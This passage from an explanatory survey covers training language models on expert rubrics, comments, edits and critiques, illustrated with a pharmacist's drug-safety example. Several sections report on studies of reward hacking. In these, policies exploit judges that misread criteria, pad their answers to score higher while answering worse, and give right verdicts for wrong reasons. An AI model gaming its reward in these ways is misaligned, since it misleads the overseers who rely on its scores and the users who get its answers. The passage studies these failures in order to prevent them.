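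On the remaining prompts, the share of criteria met rose from 57.9 to 73.4 percent. The model also improved on two tests by other organizations, from 28.2 to 36.6 percent on AdvancedIF and from 41.1 to 51.2 percent on MultiChallenge. Both tests include long conversations, whereas every training prompt was a single message, so the model seems to have learned to keep track of requirements more generally. The gains are large for so few prompts, but they come from one training run, and the only comparison is with the same model before training. Training on votes on the same prompts, or on rubrics written by a model, might have produced similar gains.

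In *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang et al., 2026), Gemini 3 Pro drafted a rubric for each medical question. Physicians corrected batches of 500, and the corrected rubrics became examples for the next round. By the end, 96.4 percent of the drafts passed expert review.

Their rubrics separate safety from everything else. An answer gets a weighted score S₁ for meeting the main criteria, a count S₂ of extra merits such as empathy, and a count S₃ of safety violations. The reward is

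$$R = \text{clip}(S_1 + \alpha S_2,\; 0,\; 1 + \beta) - \lambda S_3$$

where "clip" keeps the first part between 0 and 1 + β, α sets the value of each extra merit, and λ is at least 1 + β. One violation therefore cancels the highest possible score for everything else. If the pharmacist listed "tells the patient to take ibuprofen" as a violation, no amount of empathy or detail could earn such an answer a positive reward.

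The scores come from a reward model trained on pairs of answers with a separate preference label for each criterion, much as Torne and colleagues' robot model learned from separate votes on hygiene and speed. Without the criteria, the reward model's accuracy fell from 88.5 to 83.2 percent. Replacing the strict safety rule with an ordinary deduction lowered its accuracy on safety from 90.3 to 82.7 percent, and the policy then wrote very long answers to outweigh its violations. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the paper's main results give different figures for the same full model (90.3 percent for proficiency and 87.4 percent for safety).

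### Comparisons with votes

None of these experiments compared experts' rubrics with votes by the same experts. The baselines differ a good deal:

| Study | Experts' part in the rubric | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Physicians wrote it, in one experiment | A model's ratings and model-written rubrics |
| Mehta and colleagues | Experts wrote it | The untrained model |
| Bansal and colleagues | Experts graded examples | Automatic search scores |
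| Geng and colleagues | Physicians corrected a model's drafts | Existing preference labels and other rubric methods |
| Goel and colleagues | None | The untrained model |

Geng and colleagues used their rubrics to relabel the answer pairs in UltraMedical, a public collection of medical preferences. A reward model trained on the original labels scored 80.5 percent on UltraMedical's benchmark. Training on the new labels raised the score to 81.9 percent, and training on separate labels for each criterion raised it to 83.6 percent. They also report that policies trained with their reward model beat policies trained on UltraMedical's preferences on HealthBench and on their own test.

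These results favor criteria over bare preferences, by a modest margin for the reward model. But different people and models produced the two sets of labels, and GPT-4.1 applied the rubrics to the answers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the feedback's form from that of its quality. The developer therefore can't use these results to decide whether the pharmacist's afternoon is better spent writing criteria or casting votes.

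### When the judge misreads a criterion

A policy in training will find answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. Every 25 training steps, they had three stronger models check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. They counted a mark as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

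With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, the share of new marks that were wrong rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the stronger models on 83 percent of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92 percent, so a moderate gap in accuracy grew much larger once a policy was optimizing against the judges. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini lost a quarter of its improvement after step 200, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving.

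This also casts some doubt on Gunjal and colleagues' results, because they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both training and testing. A policy that had learned to exploit the judge would also have scored well on the test.

Wording criteria better can prevent some marking errors. In 36 percent of the wrong marks, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. The pharmacist should therefore make "states the bleeding risk" and "names a safer painkiller" separate criteria. In another 35 percent, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied.

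Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This probability rises as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. In training with the weaker judge, it stopped rising partway through, at about when scores from the stronger models peaked, while the training judge's scores were still rising.

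### When the criteria miss the purpose

Even an accurate judge will miss qualities that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, even with their better judge, models grading with the rubric preferred the trained policy, while models grading without it preferred the untrained one. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of particular content, so adding more content raised scores.

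*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured the same problem in medicine, using a policy with 4 billion parameters and two sets of HealthBench criteria. "Coverage" is the score on the criteria written for individual conversations, and "appropriateness" is the score on the consensus criteria, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right.

| Training reward | Coverage (%) | Appropriateness (%) |
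|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | **54.1** |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Grouped criteria | **35.0** | 36.8 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria, one of which required it not to bury the referral in text. Two judge models that compared answers without a rubric also chose the untrained model's more often, one in 66 percent of pairs and the other in 94 percent. In creative and other writing tasks, however, both judges almost always chose the trained model's answers.

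The researchers attribute the problem to calculating the reward as a sum. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an additional relevant item without analysis raised it by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model can therefore increase its reward more by adding easy items than by getting the main decision right. Length was more a symptom than a cause, because shortening the answers by 42 percent did not change their appropriateness.

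To address this, they group the criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a "failure clause" that cancels its credit if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the lost appropriateness, and having the judge rate the whole list at once recovered nearly 40 percent. The second result agrees with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that a single rating works better than a sum. But no version restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level. The researchers reply that the untrained model scored well on this measure by giving cautious answers that left out most of what the other criteria required.

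The choice of groups affects the scores, as the pharmacist's rubric shows. If the warning and the safer painkiller form one group, answer B loses credit for the warning because it names no alternative, and A and B both earn 0.2. If the warning and the plain language form a group instead, B earns 0.7 and A earns nothing. A model chose the groups in this experiment, but the pharmacist is the one who knows which criteria can make up for each other.

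Both studies trained on rubrics from RubricHub, a collection that language models generated, so they are not direct evidence that experts' rubrics fail in training. But physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations, and scores on those criteria improved while the answers got worse, so having an expert write the items doesn't remove the weakness of adding them up.

Researchers have proposed several other remedies. Goel and colleagues limited the length of the final plan after finding that training made plans much longer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the policy can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for exploitable criteria and repairs them before training, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the policy's errors.

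Shankar and colleagues' participants revised their criteria while grading, and a pharmacist could also do this partway through training by reading the highest-scoring answers. Those answers are the most likely to exploit a gap in the rubric, and reading twenty of them would take less time than writing a new rubric.

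## Training a model on suggestions and edits

A suggestion describes a better answer, so a developer can have a language model write that answer and train the policy on it, without first converting the suggestion into a score. With a rubric, the policy gets a score for each answer and has to find better ones by trial and error.

### Imitating a revised answer

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, introduced a simple way to do this, and they tested a refined version on far more data in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023). They call it imitation learning from language feedback. It has five steps:

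1. A model writes an answer.
2. A person comments on it in their own words.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the answer and the comment, and writes several revisions.
4. An automatic check picks the revision that best follows the comment.
5. The developer fine-tunes the policy to write the chosen revision when it sees only the original prompt.

The 2022 version picked the revision whose numerical representation was closest to the comment's. In the 2023 version, a language model answered yes or no to whether a revision y′ follows the comment f on the first answer y, and the score was

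$$R(y') = \frac{p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, f, y')}{p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, f, y') + p(\text{No} \mid x, y, f, y')}$$

This number is used only to choose one revision, y*. The training loss for y* is −log π(y* | x), the same as for any text a model learns to imitate.

Suppose the pharmacist reads answer A and writes, "Open with the bleeding risk and mention paracetamol as the alternative." One revision does both. Another puts the warning in its last paragraph, and a third opens with stomach bleeding in general and never mentions warfarin. If the check scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, the policy learns to write the first one in reply to the patient's question. The policy's input during this step includes neither answer A nor the suggestion.

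However, imitation gives every word of the revision equal weight, so if the revision kept A's paragraph on meals, the policy learns that paragraph as thoroughly as the warning. The check also tests only whether the revision follows the suggestion, so a revision that recommends paracetamol at the wrong dose could still be chosen.

For the 2022 experiment, the researchers themselves wrote comments on 100 summaries of Reddit posts. Evaluators preferred summaries by the model trained on revised summaries to those by Reddit users 51 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for a model trained on the unrevised summaries. The test used only 100 posts, so the standard error was 5 percentage points.

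The 2023 experiment used 5,000 comments from paid annotators, who named the most important shortcoming of each summary. The annotators also wrote their own summaries, which served as a harder standard because evaluators preferred them to the Reddit users' summaries 72 percent of the time.

| Method | Preferred to the annotators' summaries (%) |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote the first summaries | 22.5 |
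| Imitating the first summaries | 27.3 |
| Imitating the annotators' summaries | 28.9 |
| Imitating the revisions | 31.3 |
| Imitating the revisions, then choosing the best of 64 attempts with a vote-trained reward model | **50.8** |

The same annotators also voted on pairs of summaries. A reward model trained on those votes picked the best of 64 summaries by the original model, and its picks beat the summaries from every model trained only by imitation. That comparison favors votes, because the imitating models had only one attempt at each summary. Combining the two methods did best, although that result comes from a separate evaluation with different comparison summaries. Comments and votes therefore seem to have contributed different things.

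The 2023 experiment also had the model revise summaries without any human feedback, a test missing from CH-Wang and colleagues' work on rewriting marked spans. Evaluators preferred these revisions to the first summaries 59.4 percent of the time, compared with 63.9 percent for revisions made with the comment and 69.1 percent for those made with both the comment and the automatic check. So about half of the largest improvement over an even split came from trying again. The comments had a clearer effect on whether revisions fixed the annotator's main point, which happened 31 percent of the time without the comment, 50 percent with it and 57 percent with the check as well.

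The check was weak. The revision it selected beat a randomly chosen one 56 percent of the time, while the longest revision beat a random one 65 percent of the time. The longest revisions' higher rate may reflect the evaluators' preference for fuller summaries more than how well those revisions followed the comments.

The style of comment also seems to matter. A hundred comments were enough in 2022, but in 2023 a model trained on 100 comments did worse than the model that wrote the first summaries. Scheurer and colleagues think this may be because their own comments in 2022 often described what the better summary should contain, whereas the annotators' comments in 2023 were more varied. If they are right, a pharmacist with one free afternoon should write suggestions instead of critiques.

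### Self-distillation from feedback

Imitation needs a finished revision. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, a paper from January 2026, do without one. They use the same model in two roles. The student answers the question, and the teacher is the same model with the feedback added to its prompt. The teacher doesn't write anything. It rereads the student's answer and gives, at each position, the probability of every possible next word. Training then moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's:

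$$L = \sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here x is the question, f the feedback and y the student's answer up to word t. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Training holds the teacher's side fixed, because otherwise the model could reduce the loss by ignoring the feedback. The effect on a possible next word v is

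$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Words that became more likely once the model had read the feedback get a positive value, and training makes them more likely without it.

Suppose answer A begins with "Take". The student gave "Take" a probability of 0.30 and gave "Do", as in "Do not take ibuprofen", a probability of 0.02. After reading the pharmacist's suggestion, the teacher gives them 0.03 and 0.40. The values are log(0.03/0.30) = −2.3 for "Take" and log(0.40/0.02) = 3.0 for "Do". Most words in the paragraph on doses would get values near zero. These numbers are invented, but they show an advantage over marked spans, because this method can register an omission where the missing warning should have started.

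In the main experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B learned to solve 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. For comparison, the researchers also trained it with GRPO, which gives every word of an answer the same value. The method in the last row of the table is close to Scheurer and colleagues' method, since the model imitated successful answers it had written while it could see the feedback.

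| Training | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 27.9 |
| GRPO | 41.2 |
| Self-distillation | **48.8** |
| Imitating the teacher's successful answers | 42.7 |

Self-distillation also reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. Part of the gain came from the feedback and part from giving each word its own value. When the researchers averaged the values over each answer, the method still beat GRPO, but by less.

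This feedback came from running the code, which produced error messages and failed tests, and from correct solutions the model had found in other attempts. No person wrote any of it. At an earlier point in training, accuracy was 39.9 percent with error messages alone, 42.6 percent with the model's own solutions alone, and 48.3 percent with both. A comment such as "leaves out the fact this patient most needs" is much vaguer than a failed test, and the model would have to work out which fact the pharmacist means.

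The method depends on the model's ability to interpret feedback. Its advantage over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Training can also become unstable because the teacher changes along with the student. Accuracy reached only 36.1 percent when the teacher changed freely, compared with 48.8 percent when it was frozen and about 50 percent when it changed slowly.

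### Reinforcement learning from text feedback

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, published the following month, keep the written revision but add a reward. They wanted a policy whose first answer is good, since users rarely want to supply a critique. The policy answers, receives a critique and revises. Training then changes the probability of writing revision y′ directly from the original question, in proportion to

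$$A_i = R(x, y'_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(x, y_j)$$

where R is the reward and the average is over the N *first* answers. Suppose four first answers to the ibuprofen question earn 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 on the pharmacist's rubric, an average of 0.4, and all four revisions earn 1.0. Each revision gets a value of 0.6, so the policy learns from all of them. If training compared the revisions with each other, as GRPO normally would, every value would be zero, even though the critiques had worked perfectly.

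Strictly speaking, training should also correct for the policy having written the revision after seeing a critique. This correction multiplies together one ratio per word, so it becomes very unstable over a long answer. Song and colleagues leave it out, which introduces a small bias but gives better results.

The second method trains the policy to predict the critique, using an extra loss −log π(c | x, y) for critique c. Given the question and answer A, the policy learns to write something like "leaves out the fact this patient most needs". This lets it learn from failed attempts, since each one comes with a critique. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, a policy that learns only from rewards needs roughly a thousand attempts to get a reliable signal.

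The trained model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The table shows the quality of its first answers after training. Writing scores run from 1 to 10.

| Task | Before training | Reward only | Reward, with critiques before a second try | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Knights and Knaves) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | **88.0%** |
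| Competition math (MATH500) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | **56.7%** |
| Stories (LitBench) | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | **8.8** | 8.4 |
| Varied writing (WritingBench) | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.3 | **6.7** | 6.4 |

In the fourth column, the policy saw critiques and received rewards for both attempts, but it learned to use the critiques without learning to answer well on its own, and its first answers were hardly better than with rewards alone. Replacing each critique with a statement only saying whether the answer was correct also gave worse results, so the content of the critiques mattered. The gains in math are much smaller than those in the puzzles.

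These critiques came from Qwen3-235B, a far larger model than the learner, and language models also graded the writing. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger model's knowledge. A pharmacist's comments would also contain knowledge the learner lacks, so they might help in the same way. But both methods need feedback on new answers throughout training, many more than a pharmacist could read. Scheurer and colleagues' method is more practical for human feedback because it can make a single pass through a fixed set of comments. To use the newer methods with expert feedback, a developer would probably have to train a model to comment as the expert does.

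### Comments and edits from thousands of people

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on human comments, and a second one on human edits. The data belongs to the same project as the HelpSteer3 votes. More than 7,000 annotators took part. Some wrote comments of 2 to 10 sentences each on 81,642 answers. Others then edited 14,461 of those answers to follow the comments, and summarized their changes.

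The researchers trained a feedback model to write comments and an edit model to apply them. The edit model learned the shortcut of returning answers unchanged, and did so in about 30 percent of cases even though the comments described clear faults. Human editors keep most of the original words, so a model that copies everything predicts most of an edited answer correctly. As training material, the pharmacist's edit to answer A has the same weakness, because it adds two sentences and leaves four paragraphs unchanged.

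To fix this, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on examples of good and bad edits. Some of the bad examples were unchanged answers, and others were edits by annotators who ignored the comments and followed their own opinions, usually by cutting text. Reinforcement learning with this reward model stopped the copying.

The comments helped only on hard requests, and only slightly. On Arena Hard, an automatic test with difficult requests, a strong 70-billion-parameter model scored 85.0 alone, 84.5 with an edit model that saw no comments, and 86.4 with one that saw them. The margins of error are about 1.5 points, so these differences could be due to chance. On AlpacaEval, which has easier requests, editing scored 67.4 without comments and 64.4 with them.

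The score on Arena Hard rose to 92.7 with many drafts and comments per request and another model choosing the best result. In a small human evaluation, annotators preferred the system's answer for 16 requests and the original model's for 7, with 21 ties. If there were no real difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9 percent of the time.

All of this happens while the system is answering and doesn't change the original model. The researchers also fine-tuned the model on the system's final answers to about 22,000 prompts, which raised its Arena Hard score from 85.0 to 88.4. A weaker model of the same size rose from 62.4 to 88.8, but it was learning from a stronger model's answers as well as from the feedback.

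### Edits by professional writers

For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu hired 18 professional writers to edit by their own judgment, rather than carry out other people's comments as the HelpSteer3 editors did. The writers made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative nonfiction by three language models. About three quarters of the edits were replacements, and most of the rest were deletions. The writers partly explained each edit by giving one of seven reasons for it, most often awkward wording (28 percent), poor sentence structure (20 percent), needless exposition (18 percent) or cliché (17 percent).

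Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a paragraph and its edited version make a better training pair than two separate attempts, because the original and the edit differ only where a writer saw a fault. In blind comparisons, writers generally preferred paragraphs edited by other writers, then those edited by a language model, then the unedited ones.

The writers didn't all see the same faults. When three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made 9.4 edits per paragraph and the other two made about 6 each. Two writers marked the phrase "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", one as a cliché and the other as needless exposition. Both descriptions are fair, which suggests that writers can agree more easily on what to change than on why.

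*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used an enlarged version of this data to train a small reward model. The model was trained on which paragraph in each example was the edited one and on the scores the writer gave before and after editing. On a benchmark of 4,729 judgments of writing quality, it was right 74 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for OpenAI's o3 and 41 percent for GPT-4o.

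The reward model's accuracy varied widely between datasets. It was right 99.8 percent of the time on a dataset that pairs AI-written text with human writing, and a program for detecting AI text did just as well there. Without that dataset, the reward model's average accuracy falls to 68 percent. On votes from the general public, it was right 51 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Those votes may be noisy, or the public may not share the writers' taste.

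The researchers also trained language models on the steps of the edits: finding a faulty phrase, writing a replacement and inserting it. Each model wrote 20 edited versions of a draft. Nine professional writers then ranked the draft, a random edited version and the version that the reward model scored highest. On average, the draft ranked 2.26, the random version 2.09 and the highest-scoring version 1.58, where 1 is best. Learning to edit improved the drafts only a little, even though the researchers had removed versions that scored below the draft. Choosing among the edits with the reward model improved them much more.

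### Edits made in the course of work

Experts also edit AI drafts as part of their jobs, so a developer can collect these edits at no extra cost. Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech, in *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, used such edits to train a model in a large university course on probability. For each student's solution, a teaching assistant saw two drafts of feedback and could send one unchanged, edit one or write something new. Sending a draft unchanged gave one preference pair, in which that draft was preferred to the other. Editing a draft or writing new feedback gave two pairs, in which the teaching assistant's text was preferred to each of the drafts. After each assignment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on these pairs with DPO and used the new version for the next assignment.

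Ten current or former members of the course staff then compared feedback without knowing its source, and preferred the trained model's in 56.8 percent of cases and GPT-4o's in 40.2 percent (p = 0.007). This is good evidence that a small model can learn what a particular group of experts wants. It is unclear how much the edits contributed, because the pairs also included plain choices between drafts, and one of the two drafts usually came from GPT-4o. By an automatic measure, the trained model suggested improvements in 16 percent of cases, compared with 32 percent for teachers. Assistants with a lot of homework to grade may have accepted correct, friendly drafts without adding what they would have written from scratch.

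*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to interpret a user's edit from y to y′ as a training signal. Here, σ is the Bradley-Terry function that turns a difference in rewards into a probability.

| Reading | Training | Weakness in the pharmacist's case |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Maximize $\log \pi(y' \mid x)$ | Also teaches the padding the pharmacist didn't bother to cut |
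| Preference | Maximize $\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y' \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}\big)$ | Teaches that the edited answer is better, even if it is still poor |
| Cost | Predict the amount of editing an answer needs, then train the policy to need less | Counts a long cut as worse than a short, vital correction |

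Reading edits as preferences assumes that users are more likely to change y into y′ than the reverse, by the same factor that y′ is more likely than y under the ideal policy. Misra and colleagues prove that edits then follow the Bradley-Terry formula. They also assume that a user has some chance of producing the best possible answer from any draft. That chance is very small for a busy pharmacist who fixes only the dangerous part of a long answer.

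Because each reading works better in some conditions than in others, Misra and colleagues train a policy on each and choose among them during use. For request t, the system picks the policy with the lowest value of

$$\frac{C(\pi)}{N(\pi)} - \alpha \sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(\pi)}}$$

where C is the total editing its answers have needed so far, N is how often the system has used it, and α sets how much benefit of the doubt a rarely used policy gets. In two writing tasks, this did better than relying on any one reading. The users were simulated, however, each with a hidden preference that the edits expressed.

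A patient who receives answer A may not know that anything is missing and so would leave it unedited. If the amount of editing is treated as a penalty, that answer would get a perfect score. In ordinary use, anyone's edits can therefore teach a policy about tone or format, but only edits from people who know about drugs can teach it about drug safety.

### Suggestions applied where they don't belong

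A suggestion, unlike an edit, may apply to many answers, and its author rarely spells out which ones. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) give the example "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" in *RLVF*. A model that learns this too broadly stops using emojis with everyone. With the existing methods they tested, models that followed such feedback more closely also changed more in unrelated situations.

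Their remedy is to build training data that shows where the feedback stops. GPT-4 turns the feedback into prompts where it applies and others that look similar but where it doesn't. A third set contains unrelated prompts. For the first set, the model answers and then revises its answer to follow the feedback, and the two versions form a preference pair. For the other two sets, the model's original answers serve as examples to imitate. The loss combines all three:

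$$L = L_{\text{DPO}}(\text{applies}) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{imitate}}(\text{unrelated}) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{imitate}}(\text{similar})$$

The λs set how strongly training preserves the model's old behavior. Training this way reduced overgeneralization by 30 percent compared with putting the feedback in the model's prompt, and the model followed the feedback about as well where it applied.

For the pharmacist's suggestion, the first set should include questions about ibuprofen and warfarin. A question about ibuprofen from someone who takes no other medicine belongs among the similar prompts, because an answer that opened with a warning about warfarin would confuse that person.

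But deciding which questions belong in the "similar" set takes professional knowledge here. Naproxen belongs to the same group of painkillers as ibuprofen, and apixaban is another blood thinner. If GPT-4 put a question about these two drugs in the "similar" set, the model would be trained to keep answering it without the warning. The pharmacist could prevent this by checking a few dozen of the generated prompts.

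### Mistaken suggestions

Experts also make mistakes. Suppose the pharmacist suggests aspirin instead of ibuprofen for someone on warfarin, although aspirin also makes bleeding more likely. Scheurer and colleagues' check only tests whether a revision follows the comment, so it would favor the revision that recommends aspirin most clearly. In self-distillation, the teacher would raise the probability of the word "aspirin" unless the model had already learned about this risk and didn't follow the suggestion.

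Song and colleagues' method is partly protected from bad critiques because the reward doesn't depend on the critique. If a bad critique led the policy to write a revision that scored 0.2 when first answers averaged 0.4, training would make that revision less likely. But a revision that adds the bleeding warning in plain language and still recommends aspirin scores 0.7 on the pharmacist's rubric, so training would reinforce all of it, including the aspirin recommendation. A strict penalty for safety violations, like the one in Geng and colleagues' rubrics, could prevent this.

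Hübotter and colleagues tried something similar. They averaged the values from self-distillation with those from GRPO, which depend only on the reward. This helped a small model that interpreted the feedback unreliably, but slightly hurt larger ones. The feedback in those experiments was accurate, so adding a reward might help more when the feedback comes from human comments, which can be wrong.

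To deal with mistakes before training, Wang and colleagues kept the three comments that agreed most, as they did with the votes, because an annotator who disagreed with all the others was usually wrong. This makes sense when annotators have similar knowledge, but it could do harm in a mixed group. If four lay people found answer A perfectly helpful and a pharmacist found it only slightly helpful, the rule would discard the pharmacist's comment.

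Comments from models need checking too. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, September 2026), a survey, describes the quality of feedback as the main bottleneck when models correct themselves. A model that criticizes its own answers tends to overlook what it missed when writing them, and a system that stores bad feedback for later use can spread the error to new tasks. A model trained to comment as the pharmacist does could repeat the aspirin mistake in thousands of critiques.

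The simplest safeguard may be to show the pharmacist the revised answer before anyone trains on it. The pharmacist would probably notice the mistake on reading "take aspirin instead" in a reply to a patient on warfarin, and would also see where the model had carried out a good suggestion badly.

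## Training the reward model on written critiques

The pharmacist can check a few dozen revised answers, but a reward model has to judge the many thousands that a policy writes during training. A *generative reward model* reads two answers, writes a critique comparing them, and picks the better one. A developer can compare the reasons in the critique with an expert's.

Good critiques can greatly reduce the number of votes needed to train a reward model. In *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024) had language models, rather than people, criticize the answers in preference data. They then trained ordinary reward models, which output a single number, on each answer together with its critique. With critiques by GPT-4 Turbo, 5,000 pairs of answers gave better results on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, than 200,000 pairs without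 critiques, so each critiqued pair did as much as about 40 plain ones. Critiques from a less capable model, Command R+, no longer helped at 200,000 pairs, and those from a small Llama model sometimes made the reward model worse. The reward model trained with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques was also given one for every test answer, so some of its accuracy came from GPT-4 Turbo.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

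Developers usually train generative reward models on human votes, using GRPO. The model receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the vote and 0 if it doesn't, regardless of its critique. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a guess is right half the time. Suppose a reward model finds the pharmacist's real reason in 40 percent of pairs and guesses in the rest. Its verdict will be right in 70 percent of pairs, but its critique will be wrong or irrelevant in 43 percent of those. Training reinforces these critiques as strongly as the sound ones. For example, "B is better because it is brief" receives the same reward as "B is better because it states the bleeding risk", but a model that learns the first reason will later prefer short answers that omit the warning.

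*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reach the right verdict with a flawed critique, by comparing their critiques with human ones from HelpSteer3. Among right verdicts, the critique was flawed 26 percent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 percent for a specialized reward model with 7 billion parameters. In one example, a reward model called two answers about the French Revolution factually correct and chose the first for its structure. The human annotator also chose the first, but because the second contained historical errors.

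These percentages are probably somewhat high. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the main arguments from the human's and the model's critiques, and the model's critique counted as flawed if too few of them matched. A reward model with a different but valid reason would fail this test, and HelpSteer3's annotators often preferred the same answer for different reasons. The researchers checked the test against 49 critiques they had labeled by hand. Gemini agreed with their labels 92 percent of the time when it could see the human critique and 73 percent when it couldn't. For the smaller GPT-5 mini, the figures were 86 and 49 percent. The sample is small, but the human critiques seem to have contained information that the judges couldn't supply themselves.

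*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem with a stricter measure. GPT-5 split the HelpSteer3 annotators' reasons into separate points. Nineteen language models then judged each pair of responses and gave five reasons, which another model matched one to one with the human points. A model's *rationale consistency* is the average share of human points it recovers. The best models reached only about 40 percent.

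OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50 percent lower. In one case, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The annotator preferred answer B, mainly because A left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. Both models also chose B. o3 gave the same two reasons as the annotator, but o3-mini praised B's emojis and the heading labeling its ads as under 100 characters, without checking whether they were.

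When Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model on votes, its verdicts improved but its reasons got worse. Its rationale consistency fell from 25 to 21 percent, and the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 percent. The team calls this "deceptive alignment", a term other researchers use for a model that behaves well in training in order to pursue different goals later, but nothing in the experiment suggests such a plan. Checking facts is harder than praising one answer, and the votes rewarded both equally.

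### Rewarding the reasons

The remedy in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* is to multiply the reward for the verdict by a score for the reasons:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times R_{\text{reasons}}$$

The second factor is average precision, a measure from information retrieval that gives more credit for putting the important reasons first. Suppose the pharmacist gave two reasons for preferring B, and the reward model lists three. If the first and third match the pharmacist's, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. If the second and third match, it is (1/2 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.58. If the verdict is wrong, the reward is zero, no matter how good the reasons are. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its own critique.

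With the combined reward, rationale consistency rose to 37 percent. A 30-billion-parameter reward model trained this way was right 82.0 percent of the time on JudgeBench, a test that relies heavily on knowledge and reasoning, compared with 75.7 percent for one trained on votes alone. The researchers then used each reward model to train a policy. On Arena Hard, the combined reward raised the policy's creative writing score from 62.0 to 69.1. The score on difficult requests rose from 19.1 to 21.2, which could be due to chance.

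The improvement in the model's reasons may be mostly limited to HelpSteer3. On a set of creative-writing tasks with different annotators, rationale consistency was 24 percent before training, 17 percent after training on votes alone, and 25 percent after training on votes and reasons. Adding the human reasons prevented the decline but left consistency only one percentage point above where it started. Much of the rise to 37 percent on HelpSteer3 could therefore come from learning what its annotators tend to mention.

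RM-NLHF, the method in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, adds a bonus for a good critique instead of multiplying:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda s & \text{if the verdict is right} \end{cases}$$

Here λ is the size of the bonus, and s is 1 if the main arguments in the model's critique are similar enough to those in the human critique and 0 otherwise. GPT-5 mini measures the similarity. If the pharmacist wrote that A leaves out the bleeding risk, the rewards are as follows.

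| Reward model's output | Reward |
|---|---|
| "A is better because it is more detailed." | 0 |
| "B is better because it is shorter." | 1 |
| "B is better because it states the bleeding risk." | 1 + λ |

Most preference data has no critiques. In the main RM-NLHF experiment, 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had them. In a preliminary experiment, applying the bonus only where a human critique existed and using votes alone elsewhere did worse than ignoring the critiques altogether. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of reward conflicted. They added a second model, MetaRM, which learns from the critiqued pairs to predict the reward for a critique and then supplies the bonus for the other pairs. MetaRM has to keep learning during training because the reward model's critiques change, and a fixed MetaRM becomes less accurate at judging them.

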